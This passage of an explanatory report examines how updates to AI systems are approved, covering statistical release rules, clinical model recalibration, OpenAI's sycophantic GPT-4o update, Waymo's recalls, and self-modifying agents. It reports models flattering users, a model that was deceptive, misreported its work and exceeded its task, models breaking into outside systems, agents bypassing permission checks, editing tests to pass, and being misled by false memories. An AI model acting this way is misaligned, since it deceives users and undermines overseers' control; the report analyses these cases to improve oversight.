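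A candidate that passes then goes to a canary group. Lonkar also distinguishes a candidate that tests show to be harmful from one with too little evidence either way. The current version stays in place in both cases, but developers might reasonably collect more data on the second candidate if the plan allows it.

The rule calculates how much evidence is enough from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the truth. Suppose every answer gets a score from 0 to 1. The difference between the candidate's score and the old version's score on the same case then lies between −1 and 1. With *n* cases and a permitted error risk of *a*, the true average difference is at least

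measured average difference − √(2 ln(1/*a*) / *n*)

in all but a share *a* of tests. For 95% one-sided confidence, *a* is 0.05. To make the subtracted term 0.05, the evaluators need

*n* = 2 × ln(20) / 0.05² ≈ 2,400

paired cases. If the candidate then scores 0.06 higher on average, its true gain is probably at least 0.01. But if the true gain is exactly 0.05, the measured gain will be below 0.05 about half the time, and the evaluators won't be able to show any improvement. To have at least a 95% chance of showing it, they need about four times as many cases, or 9,600.

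Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how often the versions disagree, so it can require far more data than necessary. Under it, a precision of 0.01 would require about 60,000 cases. In the intensive care example, the two versions disagreed on only 6.5% of episodes, and a standard calculation that uses this rate requires about 1,760 cases for the same precision. Lonkar mentions such alternatives but uses the simpler formula, which holds under fewer assumptions.

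### Checking the evaluator

Testing enough cases doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Developers often use a language model to grade an agent's answers, and a candidate could get better grades by writing in a style the grader favors. Lonkar therefore requires a second sample, on which evaluators compare the usual grades with those from a trusted procedure, such as grading by people who don't know which version wrote each answer. The evaluators make a cautious estimate of how much the usual grader exaggerates the candidate's advantage and subtract it from the measured gain. They have to repeat this for every candidate, because the grader's error may differ from one candidate to the next.

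In the simulation, each campaign had ten candidates, each with a 50% chance of being harmful. The harmful ones lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated every candidate by 0.25, so they appeared to raise it by 0.15. Without the check on the grader, 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one harmful candidate. The three exceptions match the number of campaigns expected to contain no harmful candidates. With the check, no campaign accepted a harmful candidate.

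Good candidates raised the true score by 0.25. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the rule accepted between 53% and 76% of these candidates, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000 cases in each sample, it accepted all of them.

The check failed completely when its sample was unrepresentative. In one experiment, the grader overrated candidates by 0.05 on the cases used to check it, but by 0.25 on the main test. All 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful candidate. A company that checks its grader on easy questions and then uses it on hard ones could make this mistake.

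Lonkar gives each successive candidate a smaller share of the error allowance so that it can cover an unlimited number of candidates. The first gets about 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%, and the shares never add up to more than 100%. The candidate count can't restart after a failure.

This protection requires a lot of data. With three measures to test, the first candidate needs about 85,000 observations per measure to reliably detect a score 0.10 above the required level, including about 68,000 for checking the grader. The hundredth candidate needs 232,000. A less cautious formula could reduce these numbers, but few organisations could pay people to provide that many trusted grades. The rule is more practical when software can check the answers, for example by running a program the agent has written.

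A fixed reference eventually becomes obsolete, perhaps because it can't use data from a new camera. Replacing it could restart bio-creep, so Lonkar requires a separate "bridge test" between the old reference and the new one. The tolerances add up, so if ordinary candidates have a one-point margin and three replacements may each lose half a point, a later version can be at most 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 points below the original reference. This sum is valid only if the measure and the kind of cases stay the same.

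### Local corrections in hospitals

Evidence from one place may justify changing the model there without justifying a change for everyone. Clinical researchers have compared two ways of adapting a model that predicts a patient's risk. Retraining estimates all its weights again. Recalibration keeps the weights and adjusts only the final probabilities:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A hospital usually has to estimate only *a* and *b*, and sometimes only *a*.

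Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for a group of patients, but only 10% of them die. With *b* = 1, the hospital can correct this by setting *a* to −0.81, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.44. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 31%. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating method improved performance over leaving the model unchanged. Retraining never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* found that several methods reduced the average gap between predicted and observed survival by about 10 percentage points for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The researchers chose recalibration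 because it needed data from fewer patients.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* describes how researchers in China adapted a model that predicts complications after lung surgery. Changing one number roughly halved every patient's predicted odds and corrected the overall level of risk. Re-estimating all the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703, a difference well within the uncertainty. It also made opening the chest lower the predicted risk instead of raising it. Local surgeons may select patients for that operation differently, or there may have been too few patients to estimate the effect. Anyone sharing such a change with other hospitals would first need to find out why the effect reversed.

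Recalibration isn't always enough. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple corrections work poorly when risk factors have different effects in different places. Researchers may then have to estimate those effects again. Occasional retraining can also help. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney injury model that researchers monitored for six years. Retraining it once and recalibrating it twice, when monitoring showed a need, gave more accurate probabilities than retraining it every year.

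Small hospitals may have too few patients even for a local correction, as *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* found at two satellite hospitals in Tennessee. Data from other hospitals can help them. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, which covered 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals, models trained on data from many hospitals predicted kidney injury better than models trained on data from one, and the smallest hospitals gained most. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* suggests that a hospital could adapt another hospital's model with about 1,000 local cases instead of collecting data for years to train its own.

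### When local data changes everyone's model

More data from one kind of hospital can make a shared model worse elsewhere. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on data from all the hospitals together improved performance at both academic and community hospitals. But when they fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily declined. An approver who tested it only at community hospitals would have missed the decline.

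The study also supports updating a model when its input data change. A model updated in response to such changes did better than a locked model during the pandemic, but the reported gain of 0.44 in AUROC is hard to believe. If the locked model did at least as well as guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), the updated model must have reached at least 0.94, which is higher than any figure the study gives for individual groups of patients.

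It is also unclear how large an area a "local" correction should cover. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. It argues for finding out why a model's probabilities are wrong before correcting them. For example, if a hospital's records omit patients who die after a transfer, recalibration would make the model underestimate their risk.

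The same questions apply to the warehouse robots. A site with a glare problem could raise its detector's confidence threshold for patches of floor under the skylights. The site could use its own images to check whether this reduces false stops without causing the detector to miss people, and the change would affect only that site.

Even there, 2,400 images may provide much less evidence than 2,400 independent cases, because images from the same shift share lighting and workers. Suppose they come from 24 shifts of 100 images each, and the correlation between results within a shift is 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 220 independent images. Collecting 100 images from each of many more shifts would help more than collecting thousands in one afternoon.

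No number of images from this site can show how the change would work at the other eleven. To change the shared detector, the manufacturer needs a separate test result from each of the twelve sites. Suppose the change raises accuracy by 6 points at the site with the skylights and lowers it by half a point at each of the others. If every site contributes the same number of images, average accuracy rises slightly, even though eleven sites are worse off.

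The release board could require the candidate to stay within the margin at every site. This doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad candidate, but it makes a good one more likely to fail by chance. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing at each site and the tests are independent, it has only a 54% chance of passing at all twelve. So the manufacturer needs more images per site to test a change to the shared model than a single site needs to test its own correction.

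## Approval inside a company: OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Waymo's release criteria

A release board can require fresh test cases and separate results from every site, but someone has to decide whether it should. FDA helps decide this for medical devices in the United States. For most AI products, the company that built the new version chooses the evidence, judges it, and earns money if the version is released.

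Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and designed it to learn from the people who talked to it. Whatever it learned could appear in its next public post without anyone at Microsoft approving it. Hostile users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. It's hard to say how much of that abuse Tay had learned, because some of the worst posts only repeated messages that users had asked it to echo.

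By 2025, OpenAI had several layers of review between user feedback and a new version of ChatGPT, but it still released a model that this feedback had probably helped make worse.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated the result.

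Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. Until then, the main reward signal had limited sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and telling them what they want to hear. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal's influence, although each change had looked beneficial individually.

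Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal but 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight *w* and user approval has the rest, the total scores are

frank answer: 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

flattering answer: 0.7*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

The frank answer wins as long as *w* is above two-thirds. Suppose three changes each move 0.12 of the weight from the main signal to user approval. With any one of them *w* is 0.88, and with any two it is 0.76, so the frank answer still wins. With all three, *w* falls to 0.64 and training starts to favour flattery, a problem that would not show up in tests of each change by itself.

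Before the launch, OpenAI ran the combined model on stored test questions about subjects such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage.

The stored tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between the favourable test results and the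 concerns of a few testers, and it launched the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman posted on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paid users would follow (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

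### Why the good results were misleading

Learning systems will often produce flawed candidates, and the approval step failed to stop the GPT-4o update. OpenAI withdrew it within days, but the rollback couldn't undo decisions users had made on the model's advice over that weekend.

The evidence for approval showed that people liked the answers when they read them, but it was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but regret it six months later, and the feedback buttons don't record that later regret.

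The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had newly added as a training signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to get good ratings in the test. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as how often the model endorsed plans that experts had judged to be bad.

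OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests tracked it, so no test could block the release for being sycophantic. A written rule has little effect on approval if no test result can show that a model breaks it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. Previously it had used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It also committed to blocking releases based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. Some users would be able to volunteer for an earlier test phase, and the company would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance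 because it expected the effect to be small.

It is hard to give testers' impressions more weight without blocking good updates. If 20 people try a good update and each has a 10% chance of disliking it, there is about an 88% chance that at least one objects. A veto for every tester would therefore block most good updates. A more workable rule would let an objection delay the release until somebody has turned it into a test. If a tester said the model "feels off", for example, OpenAI could compare the old and new versions on 500 conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, using graders who don't know which version wrote each reply. That might have taken a few days, and nobody urgently needed the update.

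### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, operates taxis without drivers in several American cities. Unlike a chatbot's personality, driving has rules and a human record to compare against, and Waymo's release process is much more explicit than the one OpenAI described. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set it out. All of them worked for Waymo. The process judges each candidate by twelve criteria:

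| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and reduced the serious ones |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible each attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement, and how risky the failures are |
| Collision avoidance | How well it copes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a reference model of driver behaviour |
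| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows down or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | Test scores on traffic rules and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
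| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every escalated bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether every known risk above "very low" has been reviewed and is being resolved on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars on the road can find new risks and suspend the service if necessary |

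According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis before any major step, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new type of vehicle.

At Waymo, each test method has an owner, who proposes targets for it and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board makes the decision and also approves the targets, which Waymo fixes before each evaluation begins. A separate team, whose members didn't develop or run the tests, documents the process and looks for weaknesses in its reasoning. Another reviewer checks that team's work for bias, but all of these people are inside the company.

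### Judging the risk that remains

Waymo defines a safe release as one without unreasonable risk. The board has to decide whether the residual risk, which remains after the engineers have done what they can, is acceptable for a particular deployment. Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet combine so many kinds of risk into a single number, so the board weighs the twelve results by judgement. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single failing indicator is seldom enough to decide the outcome, though individual events have blocked whole deployments.

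The board can also approve a candidate for limited use. It can exclude dense fog, release the software to a few cars at first, or cap the number of miles the fleet may drive and divide them among cities. The cap works because

expected collisions = collisions per mile × miles driven

Suppose the tests predict 0.02 serious collisions per million miles, but the true rate could be as high as 0.1. (These numbers are invented, since the paper gives no targets.) Over 5 million miles, the Safety Board should expect 0.1 serious collisions, or 0.5 at the higher rate. Over 50 million miles, it should expect one, or five. The board could cap driving at 5 million miles, compare the results with the prediction and then raise the cap. By setting the cap, it controls part of the activation as well as the approval.

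Reviewers in Waymo's process can consider doubts like those OpenAI's testers had, because several criteria require people to examine individual events as well as averages. But Waymo hasn't published its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a candidate met them or whether the board excused a failure. The cars' performance after release is the best available check on the board's judgement.

### Stopped school buses

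In Texas, as in most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars also had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the two requirements came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because their software determined that they were in its way.

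The old feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method had presumably passed its own tests. As with the GPT-4o update, the fault arose from a combination, in this case of the old feature and the new method. Waymo's criteria cover both impeded progress and the rules of the road, so reviewers at least had a reason to look for a conflict between them.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The Safety Board decided on a formal recall of 3,067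 vehicles on 2 December, after the repair was complete. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the software fixes were sufficient. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* notes that the district was already reporting at least five violations since the fix. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost Waymo some fares but given it time to find out whether the fixes were sufficient.

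The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Testing the software alone could not have revealed this mistake, so approval should cover the software together with the people who advise it.

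Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board had also looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers is a fair way to judge whether the cars make the roads more dangerous overall. But it is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place, because one software change can correct thousands of cars and no comparable fix exists for human drivers.

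On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it was investigating whether Waymo's 2025 fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had it. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

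### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded faster to a fault on flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed for deep water and then drove into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, and began recalling 3,791 vehicles four days later. Waymo had no permanent repair yet, but it could restrict the cars immediately because it owned them all.

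Freeway construction zones caused more trouble. NHTSA warned in 2026 that the software might let a car enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. That summer, Waymo judged that freeway service could resume.

By November, three Waymo cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police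 direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the intersection recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it. The cars had received an update for that problem by 6 November, but the repair for closed lanes was still unfinished. Both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

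The number of recalls is weak evidence against Waymo's approval process, because the fleet was growing and taking on harder roads, and a company that looks for faults will report more of them. Waymo says its cars have about 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. None of the known school-bus or closed-lane cases caused a collision, so these faults would hardly have changed that figure.

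The repeated failures are more telling because they show that Waymo was too confident when it judged its own repairs. It told the public that it had dealt with the school bus problem, and it returned to the freeways after working on how its cars handled construction zones. In both cases the cars went on making similar mistakes, though the causes may have differed, as the remote assistant's wrong answer suggests. A repair needs at least as much scrutiny as the release that made it necessary, because everyone involved wants the problem to be over.

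### A release that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due in October. It would have handled longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

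In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that went wrong, and it overrode its testers' vague doubts. In 2026, it tested the candidate against the current model and stopped the launch, partly because of bad results on deception, which it had previously measured mainly to track progress. The decision became public at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference.

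This doesn't show that OpenAI's approval process had become independent. The company was already under scrutiny because its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database. Another incident caused by a model with known faults would have been very expensive, so commercial interest may also have favored caution. A harder test would be a decision about a model with slightly worrying results, made when there had been no recent scandal and a competitor was about to launch.

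Withholding a release also protects only the people who would have used the product. Those two incidents involved experimental systems that OpenAI was running itself. For a model that can act on the internet, the first internal run with access to tools is already a kind of activation and needs its own approval.

### How independent can an internal board be?

An internal board has advantages. Its members can see the training data, question the engineers and stop a rollout within hours. Waymo restricted its cars on the day one of them drove into floodwater, while NHTSA's second school-bus investigation began almost a year after the repair. The company also suffers when a release goes wrong. Waymo lost its freeway service, and OpenAI had to explain in public why it had ignored its own testers.

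But some of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as children at a bus stop, who get no share of a robotaxi's fares. Suppose an update would earn $10 million and has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost the company $100 million and other people $1 billion. The company's expected loss is $2 million, so the release looks worthwhile to the company, but the expected loss to everyone is $22 million, which is more than the update would earn. An honest board would approve this update if it considered only the company's interests.

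The pressure matters most when the evidence is mixed. A clear failure on a test fixed in advance is hard to explain away, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. With the GPT-4o update, the numbers were good and the doubts were vague, and OpenAI gave the numbers more weight. Waymo's board combines twelve results by judgement, so it will often face mixed evidence. The board also approves the targets, and it would need unusual discipline to approve one that the next release is likely to miss.

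Waymo separates the people who run the tests from those who approve the release and those who check the reasoning. This protects against one team's blind spots or enthusiasm for its own work, but less against a wish that all the teams share. The test that Wu and colleagues use for signing keys also applies here. If a chief executive can overrule a safety board or replace its members, the smallest group able to release a model is one person, however many committees review it first.

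Outside bodies can supply some of what internal approval lacks without taking over the whole decision. California's regulator did not approve software, but it could ban Waymo's cars from freeways, and it did so after the company's own judgement had proved wrong. The regulator acted late, though, after the cars had entered closed zones on three separate occasions.

A company could make its judgement easier to check by publishing a prediction with each important release. When Waymo installed the school-bus fix in November 2025, it could have stated how many violations it expected per thousand encounters with stopped buses. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film cars passing an extended stop arm, so the district could have compared the prediction with its own recordings, which Waymo neither collected nor selected.

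## AI agents that propose changes to themselves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can change how it works several times in an afternoon without new weights, whereas OpenAI and Waymo spend weeks preparing the versions that their staff approve. A company that requires approval only for new weights may therefore never review most of an agent's changes.

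### Changing an agent without changing its weights

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the software and settings around a model, including the agent's instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and the loop that controls when it continues or stops. An agent that fails to open a certain kind of file might save a note about the problem, write a small program that opens such files, or rewrite its instructions. Any of these changes the agent if later runs load the result.

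Such changes can matter more than a new model. Wei and colleagues cite results from SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, first solved 29.9% of them. An optimiser then revised its harness, for example by adding better spreadsheet previews and output checks, and gave it a learned skill (a stored set of instructions). With the same weights, it then solved 77.6%. GPT-5.5, a more advanced model, solved 37.4% before any such changes. The comparison doesn't account for the cost of the optimisation.

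A single stored memory can also work like a change to the rules. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* doesn't count adding entries to a log as a revision of the harness, but an approver may need a broader definition of a revision. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with false memories of having permission took unauthorised actions. A note that "the manager allows refunds without a receipt" could change how a shop's agent treats every customer.

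The survey also describes a coding agent that gets around a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task and saves the trick as a general repair skill. The skill is then used in later tasks without any record of the circumstances in which the agent learned it. Deleting the original record does not remove the skill.

### How Wactorz replaces a model

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs agents for months on a main computer and on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. When a user types a request, a language model writes a Python program for a new agent, and Wactorz starts it. Most of the team work for Waldiez, the company that publishes the software.

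Suppose one of these agents uses a small trained model to detect vibrations that suggest a worn bearing in a pump. The main computer stores every version of the model and identifies it by its hash. When it places the agent on a device, it specifies the exact version, and the device starts the agent only after checking the file. Wactorz can then replace the model in five steps:

1. A drift agent compares recent readings with those used to train the current version, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.
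2. If the user has set up a rule for this, the alarm starts a trainer agent, which runs a training recipe written by the user on a window of recorded readings. The result is a candidate.
3. The candidate runs in shadow mode beside the active version.
4. Operators label some of the readings as faulty or normal. Wactorz uses these labels to compare the two versions on measures such as false alarms per day and time to detection.
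5. A promotion policy sets the measure that counts, the required margin, and the minimum number of days and labelled readings. If the candidate meets the policy, Wactorz makes it the active version, either automatically or after an operator confirms. It records who or what made the switch and why.

One of the drift agent's measures is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the readings into ranges and compares the share *q* of training readings in each range with the share *p* of recent ones:

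PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose half of the training readings were below a certain vibration level, but only 30% of recent readings are. The PSI is −0.2 × ln(0.6) + 0.2 × ln(1.4), or about 0.17. As a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large shift. The drift agent also uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ADWIN, which tests for a change in the average of the model's scores.

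These measures don't show why the readings changed. The pump may be running faster during a busy week, or its bearing may be wearing out. If the bearing is wearing out, a candidate trained with a recipe that treats recent readings as normal would learn to ignore the fault it is supposed to detect. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to train a candidate but not evidence that the candidate is better.

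### Is promotion independent of the proposer?

Kasnesis and colleagues describe a loop that closes without a person unless the policy requires one. This automatic mode resembles the FDA's change control plans in that a person sets the rule in advance. Operators supply the labels, so the trainer does not evaluate its own output.

That independence depends on which readings the operators label. If they label only those that the active version flagged, faults that only the candidate detected can't count in its favor. Frequent drift alarms also lead to frequent trials, which give useless candidates more chances to pass by luck, and the paper describes no correction for this.

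The larger weakness of Wactorz is that agents running in the same process share the same privileges and are not isolated from each other. A program written by a language model could therefore, in principle, change the promotion policy or switch the active version itself. Asking an operator to confirm each promotion protects against a bad candidate but not against code that can bypass the confirmation. As a partial remedy, Wactorz can run such programs on a separate "sandbox" machine that holds none of the main computer's credentials. Promotion is independent of the proposer only if the operator uses this kind of separation and prevents the agents from changing the policy.

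Changes to an agent's own program get less scrutiny than changes to its model. When an agent keeps failing, a language model rewrites its code, and Wactorz saves the repair without human approval. An automatic check blocks some dangerous commands but misses others, such as deleting a file through a permitted library. An operator must still approve new software packages unless they are on a list of allowed packages.

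In the published demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts the people a camera sees and divides by zero when the count reaches ten. After the agent failed three times in four seconds, the language model removed the division. The agent then counted on to 11 and 12, but it no longer did what the user had asked. That was harmless in a test, but a similar repair could keep the pump agent running by making it skip every reading that crashes it, including readings from a failing pump.

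In the demonstration, a single run that took less than four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage, Wactorz created an agent, repaired it and moved it to a Raspberry Pi without losing the count. The run didn't include drift detection, retraining or promotion. Kasnesis and colleagues don't report how often repairs succeed, and nothing published so far shows whether the replacement loop promotes better models.

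### Stricter alone, looser only with a person

If a person had to approve every change, an agent would be slow to respond to danger. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) presents Antahkarana, a system that may make its own safety policy stricter without approval, but a person must merge any change that makes the policy looser.

The system gives each proposed action a risk score and compares it with thresholds in the policy. In one demonstration, after several near misses, the system proposed lowering the threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would increase the share of actions that trigger a notification from 20% to 41%. The change passed its tests and took effect automatically. Raising the threshold back to 0.80 would require a person.

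A separate component compares the old and new policies to decide whether a change is stricter, so a proposer can't get a looser policy through by calling it stricter. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system rejects the proposal if the measured effect is different. Proposals can only express policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so the proposer can't request a change to the tests.

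Under this rule, a warehouse robot could slow itself down without approval, but a person would have to approve the correction it learned under the skylights, because that correction makes the robot stop less often.

A stricter policy isn't always safer. A robot that stops too readily can block a fire exit, and staff who receive too many notifications may start to ignore them. An attacker could also stage near misses until the system blocks nearly everything. Capping how far the policy can tighten before someone reviews it would limit this.

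Many changes are also neither stricter nor looser overall. For example, a retrained detector may stop for more people and fewer pallets. Soni uses a different test for changes to what the system can do, and adopts a candidate only if it gives more verified correct answers. A gain in the model's own confidence doesn't count. As described, this test doesn't require human approval, so the one-way rule protects the safety policy but not everything that affects behaviour.

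In one run on real hardware, this process raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from checking simplified models of the design. A program examined all 291 reachable states of one such model and found no way for an action to bypass the system's controls. Another check covered all 72 combinations of inputs to the test for new capabilities. Both checkers also caught the faults in deliberately broken versions.

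These checks don't cover the learned model that produces the risk scores. The detailed account of the 291-state check is about permission to act, not how the system classifies policy changes. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from his own test suite.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but a change to the procedure for accepting skills affects every later skill. Gong and colleagues therefore call for stronger separation when an agent proposes changes to its evaluator or to the process that updates it. They argue that approval must stay with an authority that "the proposed update cannot itself modify or replace."

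In one example of the evaluator's influence, two proposals are equally likely, and one leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%, for an average of 20%. An evaluator that always chooses the second raises the rate to 30%, even though the proposer hasn't changed. The evaluator might choose this way if it rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations. If developers then revise the evaluator using the outputs it accepted, they may reinforce its tendency to overlook those violations.

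An agent's tools for testing its work are part of its harness, so it is easy to misplace the boundary between what the agent can edit and what it can't. A coding agent with permission to improve the harness could edit the tests until its code passes. Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its provisional checks, but not the final scoring or the records that determine the result.

Using a different model as the evaluator has limited benefit, because two models trained on similar data can share blind spots. Someone also has to be able to update the evaluator when its tests become obsolete. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring saved versions of the system with both the old and the new evaluator. Suppose the old evaluator gave version 3 a score of 70, and the new one gives version 3 an 80 and version 4 an 82. Version 4 is then two points better by the new standard, and the other 10 points of difference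 between 70 and 82 come from changing the evaluator. Gong and colleagues base these recommendations on other research and don't test them in their survey.

### Permissions of modified and copied agents

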